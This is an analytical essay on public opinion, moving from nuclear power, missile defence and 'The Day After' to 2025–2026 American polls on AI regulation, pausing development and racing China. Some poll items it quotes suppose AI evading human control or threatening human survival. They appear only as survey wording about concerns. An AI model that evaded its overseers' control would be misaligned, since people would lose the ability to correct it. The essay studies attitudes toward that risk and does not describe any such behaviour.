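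Public opinion does not seem to fully explain government policy on nuclear power. The British and German cases fit that explanation, since opinion was stable in Britain but not in Germany. Japan's public, however, turned against nuclear power at least as decisively as Germany's, yet when the government announced in September 2012 that it would phase out nuclear power before 2040, it qualified the promise within days. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a phase-out plan it could return to. Poortinga and colleagues point out that environmental groups in Japan had little access to the officials who made energy policy.

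### What the news media offered

Similar accidents may produce such different reactions partly because people understand them through different stories. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, the sociologists Gamson and Modigliani traced these stories through American media coverage from 1945 to the late 1980s. They sampled television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns around major events.

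They called each story a package, meaning a central idea of what the issue is about and the metaphors, slogans, historical examples and images that people use to express it. The researchers first collected these elements from the writings of officials, industry and campaigners. Coders then looked for them in each news item or cartoon, so the researchers could count how often each package appeared in each medium and period. One item could contain several packages.

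| Package | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Progress | Nuclear power is part of technological and economic advance |
| Energy independence | It frees the country from foreign oil |
| Soft paths | Society should choose small-scale, renewable energy instead |
| Public accountability | Companies run it for profit and hide its dangers |
| Not cost effective | It costs more than it is worth |
| Runaway | People have started something they can no longer control |
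| Devil's bargain | It brings great benefits now at a terrible price later |

The progress frame had little competition in the 1950s and 1960s. When part of a reactor core melted near Detroit in 1966, the accident received little publicity, and it became widely known only after the book *We Almost Lost Detroit* appeared in 1975. By then the progress frame was competing with the energy independence, soft paths and public accountability frames. After Three Mile Island, the public accountability and runaway frames dominated coverage, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, which cites a *Time* cover headlined "Nuclear Nightmare" as an example. The Chernobyl accident strengthened both frames.

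Gamson and Modigliani argue that this history helps explain why support declined before Three Mile Island, why it rebounded once the publicity faded, and why people wanted nuclear power but not a plant nearby. People who see nuclear power as a devil's bargain, both useful and frightening, can sincerely give poll answers that seem contradictory. After the accident, 67 to 75% of Americans approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 21 to 26% would have objected to new licences under stricter safety standards.

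The study did not compare people who had seen different coverage, so it cannot establish that coverage changed opinion. It treats media and opinion as parallel systems that influence each other. A free press does not seem necessary for an accident to change minds. After Fukushima, support in China fell three times as much as the average across the 41 countries, although China scored only 15 out of 100 for press freedom.

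### Why support came back

Common Dreams (2016) reported that 54% of Americans opposed nuclear energy in 2016 and 44% favoured it, the first majority against it in Gallup's series. Republican support had fallen from 68% to 53% in one year. Gallup suggested that support fell because petrol was cheap and people saw little need for more energy. It also suggested that high inflation after 2021 may have helped reverse the fall.

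Some Gallup results fit poorly with the idea that worry about energy raises support for nuclear power. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about the availability and cost of energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support for nuclear energy rose. In March 2026, after the war with Iran had begun, Gallup found no significant increase in worry, yet the share wanting more emphasis on nuclear power was the highest since Gallup first asked the question in 2013. Bisconti Research reports that people who call energy a serious problem are more supportive of nuclear power, but this correlation does not show which opinion came first. A national fall in worry also cannot by itself explain a national rise in support.

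Climate policy is a more plausible reason for growing support for nuclear power among some groups than among others. Even before Fukushima, British researchers described a "reluctant acceptance" of nuclear power as a lesser danger than climate change. In America, Gallup found that the share of Democrats wanting more emphasis on nuclear power rose by ten points between 2021 and 2026. But between 2023 and 2025 the increase in support for using it came mainly from Republicans, up 12 points, and independents, up eight. In the same poll, 79% of Republicans wanted the country to concentrate on fossil fuels, so few of them can have changed their minds mainly to cut emissions.

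Demand for electricity is rising as technology companies build data centres, and several of these companies have promised to buy or finance nuclear power. This may have contributed to the most recent increase in support. It cannot have started the recovery, because support had reached 55% by 2023 and most of their large nuclear deals came later.

Nuclear power has also become less of a party issue than other sources of energy, at least on some questions. In the 2026 poll, 50% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, compared with 35% and 88% for solar power. The parties differed more on other questions. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power expansion sees bipartisan support in Pew survey* (2025) reports a 17-point gap on new plants in Pew's 2025 survey, and Gallup found a 28-point gap on the use of nuclear energy. The nine-point gap on emphasis makes it easier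 for support to grow in both parties, but it does not explain why support grew.

The 2026 poll gives little support to the idea that opinion recovered because people forgot the accidents or because a generation grew up without them. Americans under 35 were more willing than those over 55 to have a plant in their area, but slightly less likely to want more emphasis on nuclear power. The poll had about a thousand respondents, so neither difference is precise. No study of the recovery has a design as good as the Dutch panel's or the Swedish fallout comparison's, and the evidence for each explanation is mostly that the proposed cause coincided with the recovery.

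### A plant in the neighbourhood

Local opinion has become more favourable too, but a majority still opposes having a nuclear plant nearby. In 2026 Gallup asked about a plant "in your area" for the first time since 2007, and found 45% in favour and 53% against, compared with 40% and 59% in 2007. Support has risen 11 points since 2001. Sixty per cent of men would accept a plant in their area, compared with 31% of women, a much larger gap than the one between Republicans and Democrats.

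People may oppose a local nuclear plant because they fear an accident or think another site would be better. The question does not separate these reasons, and it does not mention jobs or compensation. Fear of radiation cannot fully explain the opposition, since even more Americans, seven in ten, oppose an AI data centre in their area.

People who already live near a reactor often view it more favourably than others do. Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy* reports favourable majorities in repeated surveys of American plant neighbours. This is probably partly because people who dislike reactors can move away or never move in, and partly because a plant brings jobs and tax revenue. In Maine, voters statewide twice refused to close the state's only nuclear plant, by 59% to 41% in 1980 and 56% to 44% in 1982. Massachusetts voters, however, backed restrictions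 on future plants by two to one in 1982.

A nuclear accident elsewhere can reduce support for nuclear power even among people who are used to living near a plant. Huang (2013) surveyed separate samples of residents near the Tianwan plant in eastern China before and after the Fukushima accident. The later sample saw more risk in nuclear power and was less willing to accept it, although nothing had gone wrong at Tianwan.

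## How stories and historical comparisons affect support

Gamson and Modigliani traced media packages that competed with one another within one country. A government can also build a programme around a single story of what a technology will do for the nation. People who accept that story already have a view of which dangers matter and what would count as failure, so the same programme can seem necessary in one country and reckless in another.

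### National stories about the atom

In December 1953, when most people associated nuclear technology with weapons, President Dwight Eisenhower presented it to the United Nations as a source of prosperity. He proposed that countries share it for medicine, farming and electricity. Under the resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, the United States gave training, research reactors and fuel to other countries, which promised not to use them for weapons.

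The United States and South Korea both developed nuclear power, but their governments justified it differently. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) explains the difference through the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a research proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, defines these as "imagined forms of social life and social order" that centre on scientific and technological projects. An imaginary is a picture of the society that a technology is supposed to bring about, and officials act on it when they write laws and budgets.

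Jasanoff and Kim argue that the United States and South Korea reacted so differently to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the anti-nuclear movement because their officials had presented nuclear power differently. American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control, and they promised to contain it. South Korean officials presented nuclear power as "atoms for development", a way for a poor country to industrialise. An accident breaks a promise of containment but does less damage to a promise of development, because on that view the worst failure would be a shortage of electricity and industry.

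Some of the difference has a simpler explanation. South Korea was a dictatorship until 1987, so opponents of nuclear power could not campaign freely after either accident. Jasanoff and Kim also studied how states justified their policies, which does not show how many citizens agreed. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* examines Buan, a rural South Korean town where residents protested against a planned nuclear waste store between 2003 and 2005. It concludes that policymakers had sidelined the residents' ideas of a good future. Support for nuclear energy in South Korea also fell sharply after Fukushima, so belief in development did not make South Koreans indifferent to accidents.

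*Nuclear Fear* (1988), by the historian Spencer Weart, traces ideas about nuclear energy to widely shared images that are older than the technology. In the early 1900s, decades before anyone split uranium, newspapers and novelists were already describing how atomic energy could bring abundance or destruction, and H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in 1914. Weart connected these images to much older tales of alchemists, forbidden knowledge and the world's end and rebirth. He also argued that people transferred some of their fear of weapons to reactors after 1963, when the nuclear powers that signed the test ban treaty stopped testing in the atmosphere.

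The timing fits this explanation. *From Activism to Apathy*, by the historian Paul Boyer, describes a national scare over fallout in 1959, when radioactive strontium turned up in wheat and milk, and a loss of interest in nuclear weapons after 1963. Opposition to reactors grew in the following decade, but so did the environmental movement, and a history of images cannot separate the two causes. Images of plenty and ruin were available throughout, so Weart's work explains why people keep returning to the same few images better than it explains why support rises or falls.

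### The nuclear freeze and Reagan's shield

In the early 1980s, two campaigns offered Americans a way out of the danger of nuclear war. One called for a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that three-quarters of Americans in a late 1981 poll expected a nuclear war within a few years. By 1982 as many as eight in ten supported a freeze, although about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. Hundreds of thousands marched for disarmament in New York that June. In the autumn, ten states voted on advisory freeze proposals, and all but Arizona approved them. About 60% of the votes were in favour, and only 52% in California, clearly below the support found in the most favourable polls.

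Ronald Reagan made his rival offer on television on 23 March 1983. Most of the speech defended a larger military budget, but near the end he called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He started a more modest programme, which *The President's Strategic Defense Initiative* (Caldwell, 1985) describes as research into whether the country could develop and deploy an effective non-nuclear missile defence within 20 to 30 years.

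Reagan's 1983 speech proposing a missile shield addressed the same fear as the nuclear freeze campaign without asking Americans to trust the Soviet Union. It also had a moral appeal that existing policy lacked, because a shield would save American lives without taking any, whereas deterrence relied on threatening to kill millions of Soviet citizens in return for an attack. Senator Edward Kennedy called the idea a "Star Wars" scheme the next day, and the name stuck. The humorist Art Buchwald joked that nobody, including the people in charge, knew what the system was.

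Many Americans supported both a nuclear freeze and missile defence. In May 1983, Gallup told people that a freeze would stop the United States and the Soviet Union from developing a missile defence, and 63% said they would still favour the freeze. In April 1984, Penn & Schoen found that 54% wanted work on space defences to continue even if the two countries agreed to a freeze.

Many physicists opposed the programme, including Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the first atomic bomb. They argued that the Soviet Union could defeat a shield cheaply with decoys or extra missiles, and that nobody could test the whole system before an attack. Several thousand academic scientists and engineers pledged to refuse money from the programme. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether laser and particle-beam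 weapons could work as a missile defence. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, was the programme's best-known scientific supporter.

The critics did not convince most of the public. In January 1985, 62% thought the system could work and 23% thought it could not, and by November the figures had hardly changed. Americans had long believed that some such defence was possible. In 1949, 60% expected scientists to develop a defence against the atomic bomb within ten years. In 1969, scientists who opposed an earlier missile defence system called Safeguard were more persuasive, but only with part of the public. Graham (1986), in *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense*, found that people with more than a college education turned against Safeguard between April and July of that year, apparently because scientists said it would not work. The general public turned against it only in 1971,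 when pollsters asked about spending more money on it.

### What the polls on the shield measured

Graham's report builds on a compilation he published with the psychologist Bernard Kramer. It gives the full wording of questions from 46 national polls on the shield and related subjects between May 1981 and November 1985. Support for the shield ranged from about a third to four-fifths.

| Date | What the pollster asked about | In favour | Against |
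|---|---|---|---|
| April 1983 | Spending billions of dollars on a laser and particle-beam defence in outer space (Harris) | 36% | 58% |
| April 1983 | Developing defensive weapons that use lasers and particle beams (ABC News/Washington Post) | 54% | 37% |
| April 1983 | Trying to develop a system to destroy incoming Russian missiles (CBS News/New York Times) | 67% | 25% |
| September 1984 | Trying to build a defensive system against nuclear missiles and bombers (Abt) | 80% | 16% |
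| July 1985 | Developing space-based weapons, with arguments about cost and whether they would work (ABC News/Washington Post) | 41% | 53% |
| July 1985 | Research on a defence against nuclear missiles, with arguments about the risk of war (DMI) | 67% | 30% |

The three polls from April 1983 differ by up to 31 points, and opinion cannot have moved that far within the month. Mentioning expense does not explain the whole difference, because the CBS question also included critics' view that the idea was impractical and expensive. People were probably more willing to let the government try something than to approve billions of dollars for it.

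The effect of each drawback is easier to see within a single poll. After 80% had supported a defensive system, Abt asked the same people about less attractive versions. Support fell to 58% if the system raised defence spending by at least a tenth. It was 57% for a non-nuclear system that let 10% of missiles and bombers through, and 44% for one that let the same share through but used nuclear explosives. The last two versions differed only in the explosives, which lowered support by 13 points. Abt did not tell people what a 10% leak would mean. The Soviet Union had more than 8,000 long-range warheads, and a tenth of that is over 800.

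People wanted a missile defence that would protect them. In September 1985 the pollsters Marttila & Kiley found 86% support for a perfect defence, but 21% for one that protected only missiles, key military bases and Washington. This was awkward for the government because the version voters wanted was the hardest to build. Support for a limited defence also depended on how the question was asked. A Sindlinger poll in May had found 61% support for defending only missiles, after telling respondents that current policy left the country defenceless.

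Wording had so much influence partly because many people had no view of their own. In an October 1985 poll by NBC News and the Wall Street Journal, 45% said they had not heard or read enough about the programme to have an opinion. Answers on whether to trade the shield for arms control were unstable. In November 1985, ABC News and the Washington Post asked a question that began by noting that Reagan considered space weapons essential, and 52% said the country should not stop developing them, even if stopping was the only way to get an arms reduction agreement. In the same month, 53% told CBS News and the New York Times that they would rather negotiate missile reductions and give up the shield.

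Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative blamed some of the opposition to it on its nickname, "Star Wars". A paper in the administration's files at the Reagan Library (2024) claimed that opposition increased when pollsters used the nickname. Graham's compilation of polls does not establish this, because some questions with the nickname got majorities in favour, some without it got majorities against, and the questions also differed in other ways. The paper also stated that 83% of Americans did not know of the 1972 treaty restricting missile defences. The figure matches a poll that had asked whether people knew of a treaty "not to protect Americans" from a Soviet attack. When pollsters asked a more neutral question later that year, 64% had not heard of the treaty.

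Opinion also changed when the wording stayed the same. Approval in the ABC News/Washington Post series rose from 41% in July 1985 to 48% in October and 55% in November, when Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva. That rise was large, but smaller than the gap between the highest and lowest polls of April 1983. In a later study of more than 500 surveys, *The Politics of Failure* (1989), Graham concluded that attitudes to arms control were fairly stable, and that leaders needed to describe policies in words that fitted those attitudes. Reagan's promise of protection did this, but Americans had an equally settled wish for arms agreements, which his critics could appeal to.

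### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and its surroundings. Both sides of the nuclear freeze debate expected it to change opinion. Freeze groups organised viewing parties, while conservative commentators warned of public hysteria. Psychological helplines prepared for distressed viewers, but few people rang.

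Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, conducted random national telephone surveys before and after the film *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. Views of armaments and nuclear war changed little. The one surprise was that Reagan gained support, as presidents often do in an international crisis. The researchers also examined communications to the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement.

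In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) questioned members of the public two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards, asking about feelings and intentions as well as policy. The salience of nuclear war changed substantially. People thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and felt less able to help prevent one, but were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities. Many of these changes also occurred in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the controversy around it, although other news in those weeks may have contributed.

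So the film had much less effect than either side had expected on people's policy views, but not on how they felt about the subject. One reason may be that it told viewers little they did not already believe. Most Americans in the late 1981 poll that Overpeck cites already expected a nuclear war. Viewers could also agree that nuclear war would be terrible and still disagree about how to prevent it. Secretary of State George Shultz said on ABC straight after the film that the horror it showed was the reason for the government's policy. Overpeck describes two families on opposite sides of the debate who both came away with their views confirmed.

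Comparing viewers with non-viewers also understates any effect the publicity had on both groups. This cannot explain the results of the same-night surveys, but those surveys may have missed slower changes. Films about other threats have had equally weak effects on policy views. William Adams, who worked on the same-night surveys, later tested *Amerika*, a 1987 series in which Soviet occupation troops travel under a United Nations flag. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reported that 49% of his sample thought the United Nations was doing a good job before the series, and 50% of those questioned again thought so afterwards.

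Surveys do not support the claim by Physicians for Social Responsibility (2018), in *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"*, that the film played a major role in shaping American opinion. The group had campaigned around the broadcast. There is a better case that the film influenced Reagan, who saw it early and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film and other events that autumn led Reagan to reverse his rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on foreign policy, since Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe, but reports that Reagan ordered faster research on the shield. If so, freeze campaigners had welcomed a film that helped the programme they opposed.

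### Manhattan, Apollo and CERN as labels for AI

People who propose large AI programmes often compare them to older ones. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at all mental work. In November 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which combines federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models to speed up research. In the order, he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, while his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, compared it to Apollo. Neither comparison fits well, because Genesis is meant to speed up many kinds of research and has no single goal like building a bomb or landing on the Moon. It is also not mainly a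 programme to control AI.

Calling a programme a new "Manhattan Project" makes it sound urgent and makes secrecy seem natural. The original project's leaders believed they were racing Germany to build a bomb. Allied investigators discovered in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued anyway. The American lead lasted only four years, because the Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the project, tested its own bomb in 1949. The government also owned the laboratories and the bomb material, whereas private companies own today's most advanced AI systems. Voters had no chance to refuse the original project, so it is not evidence that they would support another. These differences give some support to Gibbons's complaint that nuclear analogies mislead AI policy.

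Apollo is a more favourable comparison because it was civilian, public and successful. It also had a clear end, since the race was over once astronauts had landed and returned, and the landing left no continuing threat to manage. Reaching superintelligence first would not end the danger, because someone would still have to control the system and rivals could still build their own. People who make the comparison also rely on a flattering memory of Apollo, which was less popular in the 1960s than many now assume.

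The phrase "CERN for AI" appeals to people who would rather share a technology than race for it. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. States could accept those terms because particle physics gave them no new weapon to keep secret. Advanced AI could well have military and commercial uses, and publishing everything might spread dangerous knowledge. CERN also has no authority over other laboratories, so an AI laboratory modelled on it would not put AI under international control. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" handle these problems differently.

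These labels may mean less to the public than to the people who choose them. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a December 2025 survey with an effective sample of 2,774 British adults, found that politicians and other elites spoke of AI in terms of journeys, races and war, while members of the public, describing it in their own words, more often mentioned brains, machines, monsters and fakes. The most common elite metaphor, AI as a journey or path, made up 2.3% of the public's descriptions. A survey could test whether the historical labels affect support by giving different groups of respondents different names for the same programme. The missile defence polls suggest that cost and who gets protected would matter more than the name.

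### The race with China

The Manhattan and Apollo comparisons both involve a rival, and rivalry has long been an argument for large programmes. In July 1985 DMI, the firm of Reagan's pollster Richard Wirthlin, asked Americans how they would react if the Soviet Union was doing advanced research on a missile defence similar to the American one. Sixty-four per cent said they would be more likely to support American research, and 5% less likely. People are poor judges of what would change their minds, so this is weak evidence that Soviet research would actually have raised support. The threat of a race could also count against missile defence. In a Roper poll that month, 56% found it convincing that a shield would give the United States an edge over the Soviet Union, but 62% found it convincing that the Soviet Union would try to overcome the shield and so speed up the arms race.

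The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution in AI development, ran two early polls testing the argument that the United States should develop powerful AI before China does. In September 2023, YouGov asked 1,118 Americans five questions about this for the institute, and Vox reported that most respondents rejected the argument each time. In one question, 67% wanted limits on how powerful AI models could become, even if American companies risked falling behind China, and 14% disagreed. In June 2024, the institute asked 1,040 Americans to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. According to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred the careful approach.

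The 2024 question was not a fair test of fear of China, because it described the careful approach as a way to stop the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Respondents worried about China therefore had good reason to choose it. Another item in the same poll had a similar problem, as both options assumed that the United States was ahead and would stay strong enough to choose between them. Half of voters wanted the country to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China.

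Naming China was not enough to produce a majority for speed in 2023 and 2024. The published figures include no comparison group that answered without hearing the argument, so we can't tell how much it changed people's answers. The figures are also too old to establish what Americans think now. The 1985 polls suggest that a proposal to protect the country from a rival's AI might win more support than a proposal to beat the rival, even if both involved much the same research.

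### Extinction or everyday harms

Campaigners who want controls on AI disagree about which danger to emphasise. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans that October. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, a forced-choice method called maximum difference scaling. Respondents saw each message three or four times on average.

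Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, and that public concern about these issues could create demand for wider controls.

The experiment supports the ranking but not the whole strategy. Maximum difference scores are relative, so one message always comes last even if all of them are persuasive. The researchers did not measure whether reading a message changed people's views or led them to sign a petition. In their focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular one about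 an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weak result for extinction partly by people's reluctance to think about death. That doesn't easily explain why messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, inequality or mental health. Their other explanation, that people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives, fits better. They also cite *The Day After* as a film that changed opinion and policy on nuclear weapons, but the same-night surveys contradict the claim about opinion.

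Some critics of extinction warnings object that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from harms people already suffer. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. A campaign can therefore probably mention both without either undermining the other, but the experiments did not test whether either kind of worry makes people willing to pay for a programme.

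## What the public thinks about advanced AI

By the end of 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and wanted stricter rules for it, but few ranked it among their most important issues. Poll results vary much more on whether people want a halt, whether they expect extinction and how much they care about competing with China. Most of that variation comes from differences in the questions asked.

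### Opinion in the autumn of 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation. NORC recruits its panel at random, so these figures avoid the main weakness of opt-in polls, which is that respondents select themselves.

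Polls in October showed similar demand for regulation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. In a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post on 9–13 October, two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI and 22% said it was doing about the right amount, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

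*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of attitudes to AI that used random samples. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every survey, but the positive share depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer. Pew Research Center offered "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose, while 9% said they were more excited than concerned. In the ABC poll, nearly everyone chose a side, with 42% calling AI good for society and 57% calling it bad. People in the same poll were evenly divided on whether AI was good for them personally, which means many people who think AI is bad for society do not feel harmed by it themselves.

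### How many people want to stop

Support among Americans for halting AI development ranges from about a fifth to nearly two-thirds, even across polls that all made the halt conditional on safety. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's national telephone poll offered four options for what AI companies should do. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

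The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters produced both a high and a low figure, depending on the alternative offered.

| What people could choose instead of a halt | Pollster | Share choosing or supporting a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (support or oppose a pause) | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Just under two-thirds |
| No regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% |
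| Slowing down, the current pace or a faster one | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 30% |
| Mandatory safety standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% |

A halt to AI development is popular when the only alternative is to do nothing, but most people choose a milder restriction when one is offered. The Future of Life Institute's result is therefore decent evidence that people would tolerate a pause, but poor evidence that it is the policy they want most. In the same survey, nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many must have supported both that and a pause.

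CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September in which very few wanted to stop AI completely and the most common preference was to slow it down. This doesn't contradict Quinnipiac's 30%, because a complete stop is more drastic than a stop until safety checks are done.

Polls on the current pace vary less. The AP-NORC figure was 64%, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports that half of voters in another September poll thought AI was moving too fast. The pollsters in these last two cases asked voters rather than all adults. Fox also asked about the use of AI rather than its development, and people may judge use by what they see at work or at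 school.

### Safety rules against the alternatives

Most policy questions in the AI Policy Institute's June poll were forced choices. The institute favours caution, so the exact alternatives matter.

| First option | Second option | First | Second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% | 13% |
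| Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required government review of the most capable models | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led safety standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

In the first pairing, the standards option required companies to build in guardrails against extreme risks, naming bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The other option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Few people would pick the second after reading the first, so the 78% is the least informative result in the table. Someone who wanted light regulation, or better enforcement of existing law, had no suitable option.

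The second pairing is more useful because it compared standards with a stricter alternative, a ban that would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe. Standards still won by three to one. If 78% chose standards over no regulation and 66% chose them over a ban, then between 44% (78 + 66 − 100) and 66% preferred standards to both alternatives. Standards were a widely acceptable compromise, but these figures cannot show that they were most voters' first choice.

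The fourth and fifth pairings look fairer, because industry groups and some politicians do argue for voluntary review and company-led standards. About a quarter of voters agreed with them. Voters responded similarly to two further choices, preferring a focus on safety review to a focus on AI's opportunities by 69% to 19%, and a formal review like the one for new drugs to a lighter approach by 68% to 20%. Support for coordinating with allies on AI standards was weaker, with 55% in favour and 26% against, the narrowest majority among the oversight measures that the institute compared by party.

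Pollsters that don't campaign on AI have found majorities at least as large. In the spring of 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Quinnipiac's September poll found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% against. The AI Policy Institute's sponsorship therefore can't explain the majority for safety rules in its poll.

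But the 64% of Americans who think AI is moving too fast would welcome slower development, so neither question requires them to give anything up for safety. A harder test would mention higher taxes, more expensive services or a delayed medical treatment. The questions also concern rules for private companies. People who want the government to inspect AI systems may not want it to build them, so majority support for safety standards should not be read as support for a large public programme.

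### Ahead of China, but carefully

In the CBS poll, most Americans thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China and also wanted development to slow down. These views are consistent if a person wants everyone to slow down and America to stay ahead. Many respondents had probably not thought about which goal they would give up if the two conflicted.

The share of people who say competing with China is important also depends on the answer options. Slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important. El Balad reports that 69% in a Quinnipiac poll thought it important, but that figure probably includes people who chose "somewhat important". In the same poll, 81% said safety should come before staying ahead in innovation.

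*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which about eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that would manage risks to the country, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. This was a fairer test than the AI Policy Institute's 2024 question, which presented caution as protection against foreign adversaries, but the careful option still did not mention that China might take the lead. The poll shows that rivalry alone does not make most voters want speed, but it does not show how many would accept falling behind.

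### Worry about extinction

Quinnipiac reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Other polls in 2026 found that far fewer people feared this.

| What people said | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September | 73% |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | Reuters/Ipsos, October | 62% |
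| There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | ABC/Washington Post, October | 33% |
| Extinction by AI is likely | The Argument, May–June | 27% |

The first two questions are about something that could happen, and the last two are about something people expect or think quite probable. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty could reasonably agree with the first two and reject the others. Roser treats the 73% as the share who believe that such a risk exists, which is fair as long as readers don't mistake it for the share who expect disaster. Just over half of the 73% were "very" concerned.

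People were more worried about other things. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. A programme presented as protection from criminals and hostile governments might therefore appeal more widely than one presented as protection from AI itself, though the poll did not test either description.

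### Worry without priority

The Argument, an American online magazine, also asked people which issues mattered most to them. Only 6% put AI in their top two, although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Even if all of the 6% were among the 27%, more than three-quarters of those who thought extinction was likely ranked two other issues higher.

Some people who call AI dangerous may think the danger is decades away, or that no government can do anything about it. Others may not believe it firmly enough to act on it. Giving a survey answer takes no effort, so it is weak evidence of a belief that ought to change someone's whole list of priorities. A question that allows only two answers also leaves out the concern of anyone who ranks AI third, behind prices and health care.

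AI seems to matter much more to people when polls don't make them rank issues. In a Hart Research poll of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states in the autumn of 2026, 88% wanted the party's presidential candidate to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year, according to Segye Ilbo's *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야*. A group that supports AI regulation hosted the event where the results were first presented. The voters didn't have to give up anything for the promise, and most of them would probably have asked for first-year laws on several other subjects too.

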